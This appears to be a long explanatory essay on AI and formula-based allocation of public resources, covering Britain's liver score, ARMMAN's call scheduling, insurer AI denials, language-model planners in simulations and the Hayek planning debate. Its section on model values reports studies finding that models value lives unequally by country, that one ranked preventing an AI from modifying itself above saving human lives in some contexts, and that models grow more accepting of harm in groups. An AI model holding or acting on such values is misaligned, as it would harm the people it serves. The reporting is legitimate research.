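NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022 to correct the problem. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital, although that factor had been statistically significant, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The five-year limit remained. In April 2025 seven patient organizations were still asking, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), whether the cancer correction had worked. PSC Support represents people with primary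 sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood.

### Did the liver score save lives?

The scheme's defenders have evidence that it helped patients overall. Before the scheme began, its designers simulated who would have received livers under each of the three goals, and ranking by benefit gave the best results. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

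But the scheme also replaced regional allocation with national allocation at the same time, which alone could have helped very ill patients in regions with few livers. It is therefore unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the score.

The longer record is also less impressive. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. These figures show no clear lasting improvement, though they do not prove that the early gains disappeared, because the pandemic disrupted transplants in some of these years.

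The mistake about cancer was an error of measurement. The five-year limit was also one if the aim was to save as many years of life as possible. But if the aim was to prevent deaths on the waiting list, the scheme was right to give livers to the patients who would otherwise die soonest. Better data would not resolve the conflict between these aims. If the score counted a whole lifetime, the 30-year-old in the example would come first by a wide margin, and more people in their sixties would die waiting.

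The scheme's score is designed to count only days of life, so it also gives no credit for severe suffering in patients who are unlikely to die soon. One patient, who waited more than three years, said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another described itching so constant that sleep was almost impossible.

If the score also counted quality of life after a transplant, patients like the one with severe itching would move up, because a new liver would relieve the itching. But someone with a disability that a new liver could not cure might move down, because the score would treat each year of that person's life as worth less.

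A formal review had produced draft recommendations by September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, reports that the review favoured an immediate appeals process and a simpler score based on need, which could include quality of life. The review also recommended that a new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable and that patients be able to calculate their own scores.

These changes have been slow to arrive. In November 2025, statisticians were still examining what the recommendations would do, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the benefit score as the current method. PSC Support says some changes that the scheme's advisers had agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

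In the meantime, doctors can partly compensate because livers from donors declared dead after their hearts stopped go to individual transplant centres, where doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its patients and wants doctors to keep choosing who gets them until a new scheme has proved fair. The American doctors who reviewed care-management scores could also correct a ranking but made little difference, perhaps because nobody had told them what the score got wrong.

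### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN, a charity based in Mumbai, sends free automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening. Health workers can phone them to find out why and encourage them to continue, but there are far more women than the workers can call. Since 2022, ARMMAN has used an AI system developed with Google researchers to choose which women the workers call each week.

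The system is designed to maximize the number of weeks in which women listen to the messages. Its method is called a restless bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler with a limited number of coins has to decide which of many machines to play. The machines are restless if they keep changing even when nobody plays them, as women may start or stop listening whether or not anyone phones them.

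Suppose three women have stopped listening. The system uses the past behavior of similar women to estimate how likely each is to listen next week.

| Woman | Chance without a call | Chance with a call | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Bina | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Chitra | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

A tool that ranked women by their risk of not listening would treat Asha and Chitra as equally urgent. The bandit method chooses Asha, because a call is much more likely to change her behavior than Chitra's.

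The method also includes the call's effect on later weeks. If Asha has a 90 percent chance of continuing each week once she starts listening again, the benefit of the call shrinks by 15 percent a week, so the call adds about 0.55 ÷ 0.15 = 3.7 weeks of listening in total. If she had only a 40 percent chance of continuing, it would add about 0.8 weeks.

Finding the best schedule for everyone at once is impractical, because even 1,000 women, each either listening or not, can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. If the planner earned a bonus for leaving a woman alone, her Whittle index would be the size of bonus that made calling her and leaving her alone equally attractive. The system calculates this index for each woman separately, and health workers call those with the highest values.

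### What did the trials find?

In 2021 the researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. Health workers called women chosen by the AI system in one group, and the same number of women in order of enrolment in another. The third group received no scheduled calls. Aditya Mate and colleagues reported in 2022 that listening fell about 30 percent less in the AI group than in the group with no scheduled calls, but only about 5 percent less in the group called in order of enrolment.

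The AI schedule's advantage over no calls was barely statistically significant. The comparison with calling in order matters more because it isolates what the AI added, and there the advantage was not statistically significant.

A later trial followed 9,000 women for six weeks and compared two ways to train the system. The original method aimed to make predictions about every woman as accurate as possible. The new method trained the system on how good the resulting choices were, so that it concentrated on the women for whom a better prediction might change who got a call. Only the new method significantly reduced the decline in listening. This supports the new method but weakens the evidence from the first trial, since the original method did not clearly work the second time.

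Listening is a proxy for health. In a preliminary study, women who listened more because of the AI-scheduled calls also knew more about health in pregnancy and infancy. Finding out whether their babies were healthier would take larger trials that record illnesses and deaths.

The system could also neglect people without making a mistake. Chitra might be unresponsive because she shares a phone with her husband or works long hours, and she may need the advice more than Asha does. But if a phone call wouldn't get her to listen, leaving her out is correct given the system's goal. She might need a home visit, which the system can't provide.

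### Turning a priority into a formula

A health official may want to favour some women even if that reduces total listening. To do this, a programmer normally has to rewrite the reward, the formula that sets how much each outcome is worth. In 2024 Nikhil Behari and colleagues tested whether a language model could rewrite it from an instruction in ordinary English.

An official might write that the programme should give priority to older mothers. The language model is given a list of the information available about the women and writes several possible reward formulas. A simulator then works out who would get calls and who would listen under each formula. The language model compares these results with the instruction, picks the best formula and tries to improve it. In simulations based on ARMMAN's data, the resulting formulas often came close to those people had written for the same goals.

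Suppose a call would raise a younger woman's chance of listening by 40 percentage points and an older woman's by 25. With equal weights, the younger woman gets the call. If listening by older women counts double, the older woman's gain is worth 50 and she gets the call instead, which adds 15 points less to total listening. An official who understood this might gladly accept it, but the instruction did not specify how much listening to give up, so the weight of two that the language model wrote into the formula determined the trade-off.

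A formula can also affect groups the official never mentioned. If older mothers in the programme mostly speak one language, a bonus for age would take calls away from women who speak another. Shresth Verma and colleagues proposed a safeguard the same year. The language model still suggests formulas, but a separate program chooses between them using a social welfare function that officials select. For example, the function could favour the formula whose worst score across the officials' priorities is highest. Officials can then see the trade-off and change it without relying on a language model's interpretation of a sentence.

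### When the goal is to spend less

Some systems decide whether a patient's insurance will pay for treatment. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Families sued the company in 2023. They alleged that it used these estimates to stop paying too early, and that about 90 percent of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

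A high rate of successful appeals suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the company wrongly refused care, because people with the strongest cases are more likely to appeal. Many wrong refusals may still go unchallenged, since the lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal.

In January 2026 Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, began a six-year experiment in six states. Private companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis and some implanted nerve stimulators, are necessary before Medicare pays for them. A clinician must approve each refusal. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves.

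Some of these treatments do little for many of the people who get them, so refusing them can save money and protect patients from needless surgery. But the savings count equally when a company refuses a useful treatment, and more accurate software would not remove the company's incentive to refuse doubtful cases. To find out whether the experiment helps patients, Medicare would need to track the health of people who were refused treatment and compare it with that of similar patients in other states.

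## What do language models do when they are put in charge of other people's welfare?

The liver score and ARMMAN's system apply formulas that people chose in advance. A language model can instead decide each case from written instructions and weigh competing aims itself. Researchers have tested this in simulations where models hand out work, set taxes or close businesses. The simulated population usually consists of other language models or is represented by a few equations.

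### Sharing out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) put each of 20 models in charge of a community of 12 workers. The workers were smaller language models of very different ability, and their tasks were maths problems and factual questions. The model in charge chose a worker for each task, saw the result, and reassigned the task if the worker failed. The researchers treated tasks as job opportunities, so a worker who got more of them counted as better off. They ran 63 simulations with 50 tasks each.

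They measured efficiency as the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Longer answers cost more. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one person gets everything. If four workers get 20, 10, 10 and 0 tasks, the coefficient is 0.375 and the fairness score is 0.625. The overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency, so a model cannot do well by ignoring either.

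| Who chose the workers | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: the most efficient workers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

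The overall scores are presumably averages over the 63 simulations, which would explain why they differ from the product of the other two columns.

Two simple rules did better than all 20 models, and random choice did better than 15 of them. Models that people liked best as chatbots often did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shared first place in a popular ranking of chatbots, came 19th.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favour total output over equality, but the table only partly supports this. GPT-5 High was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3, so its lower equality did not bring higher output, and no model came near the efficiency of the rule that picked the best workers. The researchers' own analysis suggests that part of the inequality came from misjudging who was good at the work. Each model saw a public rating of every worker at the start, and the models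 with low scores tended to keep trusting these ratings after the workers' results had contradicted them.

### How easily did the allocations change?

Shi and colleagues then added a few sentences to the instructions of ten of the models. Threatening a penalty for high inequality and promising a reward for equal shares each raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. The threat had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, raising its fairness from 0.49 to 0.72 and cutting its efficiency by about a quarter. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had less than half as much effect.

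Indian officials in 1976 also changed their behaviour when threatened, but they had salaries to lose. For a model, a penalty for inequality may simply serve as information about what its operator wants. Either way, whoever writes the instructions can change who gets the work. The experiment tested only pressure towards equality, so it doesn't show whether pressure to neglect people would change what models do as easily.

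The fairness of DeepSeek-V3's allocations fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when the researchers limited it to a one-sentence explanation of each choice. An agency that shortened a model's answers to save money could unintentionally make its decisions less equal.

### Setting taxes

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) put a language model in charge of taxes in a simulated economy. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model, played both the planner and 100 workers. Each worker had an earning power drawn from US census data and a short biography. One, for example, was an entrepreneur who saw high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers chose how many hours to work. The planner changed the tax rates once per simulated year, and everyone got an equal share of the revenue. The planner tried to raise a measure of social welfare that divided each worker's utility by their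 income, so gains to poorer workers counted for more.

The usual benchmark for such a planner is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate on an extra dollar at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society puts on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The number a measures how quickly incomes thin out above that level, and e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. If G is 0.5, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best tax rate is 50 percent. If e is 0.5 instead, the best rate falls to 33 percent. But e can change when taxes do, so a planner that learns by trial might have an advantage over one that estimates e once.

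With the seven American tax brackets, the model's taxes produced 93 percent more welfare than actual US rates, and a benchmark based on Saez's approach produced 114 percent more. Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the model improves on Saez's solutions, but in their results it scores 10 to 35 percent below them. They found the seven-bracket benchmark by trying variations on the model's own tax rates and keeping the best one, so the benchmark could hardly have scored lower than the model.

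The large gain over US rates is also less impressive than it looks, because the planner was partly learning to set taxes that satisfied workers played by a language model. In this version, the model determined whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and a dissatisfied worker lost a large part of their utility.

One result probably applies outside the simulation. When the planner could change taxes after every 8 steps, it reached only 62 percent of the best welfare found, compared with 90 percent when it had to wait 128 steps. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust, so a planner that acted sooner was reacting to effects that were still changing. Families take years to respond to a birth policy, so a planner that revised it every few months would have the same problem.

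Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office. Voting did not protect the third, who was always in the minority and ended up with about 25 percent less utility than the other two.

*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used language models as policymakers in three small simulated worlds. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash found good policies after far fewer attempts than older AI methods. The researchers also tested an older AI tax planner that used data on what each simulated person owned and how they traded. When they replaced all the data with ones, the planner did just as well. Unlike Tanzania's villages, its world was so simple that it could set good taxes without knowing anything about the people who lived there.

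### Do simulated citizens behave like people?

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) studied language models as citizens rather than as planners. The researchers placed 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, where the agents could work, shop and run businesses, and nobody governed the town. They tracked every rupee through 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

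When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, but wages hardly changed and owners changed only 0.3 percent of their prices. In another test, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. Almost two weeks later, they had spent only 3 to 4 percent of it by the researchers' two estimates, whereas real households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall.

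This difference would ruin a test of almost any cash benefit. If everyone spent 35 percent of each extra rupee, a grant of 1,000 rupees would lead to about 540 rupees of spending as the money passed from person to person. At 3.5 percent, it would lead to about 36. A government that tested a child allowance on a population with the lower rate would conclude that the allowance did almost nothing for local shops.

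When Regmi and colleagues switched the language model behind their agents, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth was 23 percent lower. A policy could therefore look good or bad depending on which company's model simulated the citizens. Results also depended on the length of the run. The agents' wealth ranking barely changed in two weeks, but it changed considerably in the only run that lasted 26 weeks.

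The agents were also slow to adapt. They kept inviting each other to talk although more than nine in ten invitations failed, often with an error message that they were already in too many conversations. Real people find ways around obstacles, as Romanian couples did after Decree 770.

*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language-model agents also mind losses less than people do and care less about future rewards. A simulation with such agents would probably underestimate how strongly parents react to losing a benefit and how much they value a pension bonus for raising children. But Pokhara's agents saved their windfall, whereas agents who care little about the future should have spent it quickly. The errors do not all go in one direction, so a planner cannot correct for them with a single adjustment.

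Training the agents on records of real behaviour might help. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with data from the social networks X and Weibo to make its simulated users more realistic. But no such records exist for an untried policy. Data on how Romanians behaved before 1966 would not have shown how they would respond to a ban on abortion.

Simulations also give the planner information that no government has. Karten's planner saw accurate figures for income and utility, and there were no local officials with a reason to falsify them, as there were in China in 1959. The researchers wrote the welfare function themselves, so they could measure exactly how well the planner did by that function. The simulation could not show whether the function left out something that people value.

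People can complain when a policy hurts them, but a planner who consults only simulations of them won't hear it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) considers a simulation of immigrant communities that helps officials design support services. It argues that the danger of a simulation depends largely on how much power the institution running it has over the people being simulated.

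### What are lives worth to a model?

A model's choices in a game may depend on the game's rules, so other researchers have tried to measure what models value in general. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose one outcome from each of many pairs. They used these choices to calculate a utility score for each outcome. The larger the gap between two outcomes' scores, the more consistently the model chose the higher-scoring one.

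They then calculated exchange rates between lives. The utility a model assigns to saving N people from a given country is roughly a × ln(N) + b, where a and b depend on the country. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and saving one Japanese person scores 2.3 points more than saving one American. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, the model would value saving ten Americans as much as saving one Japanese person. The researchers found roughly this rate for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, its answer may still be no.

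Because of the logarithm, small changes in the gap have a large effect on these rates. In the example, a gap of 1.6 points instead of 2.3 would cut the rate from ten lives to five. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so a model that valued everyone equally could show this only by splitting its answers evenly. A slight but consistent lean towards one country could look like a shocking moral view.

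*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such exchange rates stay the same when a model makes the choices during another task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Their broad priorities hardly changed. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another, and the rankings of human lives were among the less stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing the school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it was writing the news article.

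These exchange rates are ratios of utility scores, so they can become enormous when one score is close to zero, though this affects the median less than the extremes. The experiment also does not show whether the models' values changed or only their guesses about what a reader wanted. Either way, a health ministry would have to test a model on the ministry's own task, because a questionnaire might give quite different results.

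*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how many game tokens a model would give up to reduce the inequality between two payoffs by one token. Its method allows for mistakes, so a careless choice is less likely to be taken as evidence of the model's values.

Even consistent preferences may not affect how well a model does a task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and could predict 94 percent of the choices they had held back. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51 percent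 of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the models were simply urged to try harder, judges preferred the resulting text 77 percent of the time.

This is evidence against the idea that models secretly work towards such preferences. It is less reassuring about allocation, because the preferences did appear when models had to choose between people, as a model that decides who gets a liver must do.

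### Would a model harm some people to help others?

A planner can care about everyone equally and still refuse to hurt anyone to raise total welfare. Psychologists measure these attitudes separately with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, in which people rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could help others a great deal. Four concern instrumental harm, such as whether it is right to harm an innocent person if necessary to help several others. In people, the two attitudes are largely independent. According to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), people with more empathy tend to score higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm.

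India's sterilization campaign needed officials who accepted instrumental harm, meaning harm to some people for the benefit of others. The search for the last smallpox cases mostly needed impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's welfare. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapted a scale that measures both attitudes for use with language models and added many new statements. Most of the 15 models it tested endorsed impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, which is the safer combination in a planner.

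Models may become less cautious in groups. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared the judgments models made about moral dilemmas alone with those they made after discussion in pairs or threes. After discussion, the models rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable. This matters because companies increasingly use AI agents in teams.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models generally gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though some capable models were exceptions. But a model that ranks such outcomes low in a questionnaire may still choose a coercive policy that would meet a target.

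### The closest tests of coercion

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a language model would use coercion to change the birth rate or raise life expectancy. The closest experiment on health is Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026), in which GPT-5 nano played the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week for most of a year, the model received the number of new infections and set the share of the city's business to shut down, from 0 to 100 percent.

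The model mostly reacted to the latest figures, tightening restrictions when cases rose and relaxing them when cases fell. When given a paragraph explaining how epidemics grow, it acted earlier and cut infections by about a third. Without that paragraph, averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model made things worse. The model did not shut the city down needlessly, possibly because its instructions told it to keep the city open unless the number of cases clearly justified restrictions.

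The simulated public always obeyed. Without restrictions, each infected person at first infected two others, and a shutdown of G percent reduced this by 0.8 × G percent, so any shutdown above 62.5 percent made the epidemic shrink. If half as many people had complied and the effect had been half as large, each infected person would still have infected 1.2 others under a complete shutdown, and the epidemic would have kept growing. A real mayor would then have to choose between using more force and finding another approach, but the simulation didn't include that choice. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan note that it also leaves out public backlash and legal limits.

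A simulation can reward coercion if its citizens can neither resist nor lose trust. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes earlier work on a simulated colony whose members had to contribute to a shared resource to survive. The colony generally survived better under less altruistic leaders, perhaps because they were better at coercing the others into contributing. In India, a similar calculation would have included the sterilizations but left out the children who later went without vaccines.

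The closest work on births uses simulation to support a policy that people had already chosen. *AI-Driven Multi-Agent Simulation of Stratified Polyamory Systems* (2026) argues that regulated polyamory, shared child-rearing and changes to inheritance could together ease the problems behind low birth rates, and proposes using simulated agents to evaluate this policy. The results would depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how people behave, as Song Jian's projections did. The study does not show which policy a model would choose if told to raise births.

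The questionnaires give some reason to expect that most models would reject forced sterilization if someone proposed it openly. But much of the historical coercion was less obvious. An official who required a sterilization certificate before releasing irrigation water was coercing people through the allocation of a scarce resource. In the allocation experiments, a few sentences of instructions were enough to change who received resources from the models.

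## Would a better-informed AI planner avoid the old mistakes?

The planners in these simulations saw accurate figures for everyone they governed. Real planners often knew much less. China's leaders expected a far larger harvest in 1959 than farmers produced, and Tanzania's officials put villages on land too dry for permanent farming. If ignorance caused such disasters, an AI planner that knew much more might avoid them. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central planner could know enough.

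### The calculation debate

The argument began in Vienna after the First World War. The economist Otto Neurath claimed that the war had shown governments could plan a complex economy, perhaps even without money, as Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* recounts. Ludwig von Mises disagreed. Steel can go into railways or tractors, and a planner needs to know which use is worth more. Mises argued that only market prices can show this, and that steel and machinery have market prices only if private owners trade them.

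Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. If factories ordered 120 tonnes of steel at the official price and the mills made only 100, the board would raise the price until orders and output matched. Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* says Lange saw the market as a primitive computer that better machines would replace.

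Computers did solve part of the problem. Planners can describe an economy with an equation from the economist Wassily Leontief:

x = Ax + d

Here d lists what people want to consume, x lists how much each industry must produce, and A lists how much of each product it takes to make one unit of every other. Suppose households want 90 units of electricity and no coal. Generating a unit of electricity takes half a unit of coal, and mining a unit of coal takes a fifth of a unit of electricity. Power stations must then produce 100 units of electricity, 90 for households and 10 for the mines, and the mines must produce 50 units of coal.

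A modern computer can solve such equations for a huge number of products. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning, reports that even opponents no longer consider computation the obstacle. But it grants their objection that the planner would not know what to compute. Solving the equations does not reveal that households want 90 units, or that a mine could halve its use of electricity by replacing an old pump.

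Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, centred the debate on whether a planner can get the knowledge it needs. He accepted that finding the best plan is a mathematical problem once someone has all the data, but argued that nobody ever does. Some of the knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipping agent's knowledge that a vessel is about to leave half empty, and some is hard to put into words, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready.

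Some knowledge does not exist until people act. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) points out that workers find out which jobs they prefer by considering real options, and that nobody knows which innovations will succeed until someone tries them. Similarly, a couple may not know whether they want a second child until they are raising the first.

Hayek was writing about production. His argument implies that the people with the relevant knowledge should make the decisions, but not that markets should decide who gets a liver. Econlib (2010) quotes his conclusion that a planner who relies on statistics must find some way to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". The Matlab project did this when it let each woman choose her own contraceptive.

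### The case for an AI planner

Hayek had in mind a central office that worked from statistics, which leave out most of what people know. AI systems can also use letters, conversations and photographs. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that this technology may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted by Robson and Tosi in *AI and Political Economy*, goes further and claims that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals, because it can manage complex systems by processing masses of information with constant feedback.

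An AI planner could improve on some of the systems described earlier. ARMMAN's software predicts which women will respond to a phone call, but a language model could also read a health worker's note that a woman shares a phone with her husband, and suggest a home visit. Britain's liver score does not count constant itching, but an AI system could consider a patient's description of it. An AI planner could also revise its decisions every day, whereas China's grain quotas stayed the same after the harvest failed.

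Language models may also help predict what people want from life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This is easier than it sounds, because a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by picking what most people prefer. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first of two lives. Two people picked at random will agree 58 percent of the time, but a model that always picks the first life will agree with 70 percent of people and be wrong about the other 30 percent.

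### Could headquarters know enough?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most careful argument that AI favours central control. It models a company, such as a chain of cafes, with a headquarters and local managers. Each manager knows what local customers like. If managers cannot pass this knowledge on, the company does better when they own their cafes, because owners have more reason to learn about their customers.

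AI changes the result by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and by letting headquarters process data from more cafes at once. In the model, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of managers, and K is the number of cafes whose information headquarters can handle. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates it with the other cafes. α is the share of its value that this effort would keep if the manager worked alone. Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle information from only 20 cafes, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle information from all 100, coordination has to make effort only 1.2 times as valuable.

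Companies were already using computers to manage stores centrally before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers used live sales data to decide what each store would stock.

But these companies could see their mistakes quickly, because customers who disliked the cookies bought something else. A ministry that misjudges how many children people want gets no such warning, especially if it punishes people who disobey. The model also compares arrangements only by total output, so it cannot show whether a central planner would pursue goals that the public shares. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that central control of the economy can lead to central control of politics.

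Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that a model of companies supports such broad conclusions about command economies. He also argues that AI could instead move knowledge from the center to local decision-makers. A cafe owner might no longer need to belong to a chain if a good AI system could provide the expertise that headquarters has in areas such as marketing and supply chains. Similarly, a village clinic with an AI system as knowledgeable as the health ministry's experts could make more of its own decisions.

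### Knowledge that people keep to themselves

Recent defenders of Hayek reply that more intelligence does not solve the problem he identified. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, argue that even AI cannot close the information gaps of a planned economy or replace the market's process of discovery. The AI company Thinking Machines takes the same view in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, attributing the failure of central planning to the kind of knowledge involved, which people gain through their work and hold privately.

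People may have good reasons to keep information from an AI planner. A farmer who expects the state to take any surplus grain will lie about it to a chatbot just as he would to an official. The planner could try to detect the lie with satellite images or purchase records, but it would then rely on surveillance instead of what people chose to tell it.

A recent simulation seems to favour the planner. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a computer planner with a simulated market in the same invented economies. It scores both on eleven problems, including unmet needs, inequality and corruption, where lower scores are better. In the main set of ten economies, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31.

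Fernández Salguero warns that the simulation's design favours the planner. In a representative economy, about 41 percent of industries had no firms in the market version. The program also set the planner's rights violations to zero. Nobody in the simulation could invent a product, so it left out the discoveries that Hayek's defenders care about most. In a separate test, penalties made one kind of false report unprofitable, but the test did not cover groups who lie together.

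Past planners could easily have gotten some of the information they lacked. Tanzania moved at least 5 million people, or about a million families if the average family had five members. It would have taken 250 officials about a year to interview each family for half an hour. But the government had decided that the families' answers would not change the plan, and an AI interviewer would not have altered that decision.

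### Finer categories that people cannot see

An AI planner would not need measures as crude as the door and window counts French officials once used to tax houses. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) write that machine learning discards less information than the bureaucracies Scott described and can sort people into much narrower groups. But it still classifies people, and they argue that its categories are harder to see and therefore harder to fight.

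The main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged people by broad traits such as race and sex, and avoided poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a pattern anyone could see on a map. After the law banned this kind of discrimination, lenders turned to individual risk scores, and some systems now use signals as obscure as how much charge a person's phone usually has left. Applicants who get a bad score may not know why, or who else got one for the same reason, which makes it hard for them to organize.

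Secrecy does make a planner's rules harder to avoid. French peasants could avoid the window tax because they knew what the assessor counted. If a tax depended on hundreds of changing signals, they would not know what to change. But people also need to know how a rule works to object to it. Sarah Meredith could not object to her liver score until she learned that it existed.

It is less clear whether AI can learn the practical knowledge that older bureaucracies destroyed. Farrell calls this an open question in *High Modernism made our world* (Programmable Mutter). A language model does not work by the fixed rules that Scott distrusted, but it also lacks a farmer's years of experience with a particular field.

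### A tax system that works as intended

Even an accurate system that treats everyone fairly could take over decisions that people would rather make themselves. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI system run its taxes. The system tries different tax policies on the population, observes how people respond, and keeps revising the taxes to make incomes and wealth more equal.

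In this thought experiment, the system succeeds, but there are still several losses. It puts no value on anything outside its goal, such as people's freedom to use their own money, unless someone adds a constraint. Citizens may stop thinking of taxes as something they owe each other. The system also learns how to change people's attitudes, so it begins to influence the goals that voters are supposed to set.

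A system that promoted births could do the same. If years of carefully chosen messages persuaded people to want three children, the government could cite survey answers as proof that it was giving them what they wanted. If Goodkind is right, China's fines had a similar effect.

Mökander and Schroeder also point out that officials often soften laws by applying them inconsistently. If a machine enforced every rule exactly, people might find some of the rules intolerable. They also discuss Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that automation makes people freer, because they no longer depend on an official's whims. India's sterilization campaign supports both views. A doctor's discretion briefly protected one man at Uttawar, while other officials used theirs to withhold irrigation.

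The thought experiment depends on a national consensus about inequality, which Mökander and Schroeder admit is very unlikely. A real government would have to give the system several goals, and could protect some freedoms with firm limits. Mökander and Schroeder see an advantage in the fact that an AI system needs an explicit goal, because the public can then debate it. But that helps only where people are free to object, and they were not when Song Jian's team openly stated its target of 700 million people.

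### Would better AI have prevented the earlier disasters?

The table separates what planners did not know from what they wanted, what they rewarded and what nobody could stop them from doing.

| Policy | Main causes of the harm | Would better AI remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| China's grain quotas | Missing information, bad incentives, unchecked power | Partly, if it measured harvests independently and could change the quotas |
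| China's sparrow campaign | Missing information, unchecked power | Only if leaders accepted its forecast |
| China's birth model | Wrong objective | No, though it might find a less harmful way to reach the target |
| India's sterilization quotas | Bad incentives, unchecked power | No, and it could direct the pressure at different people |
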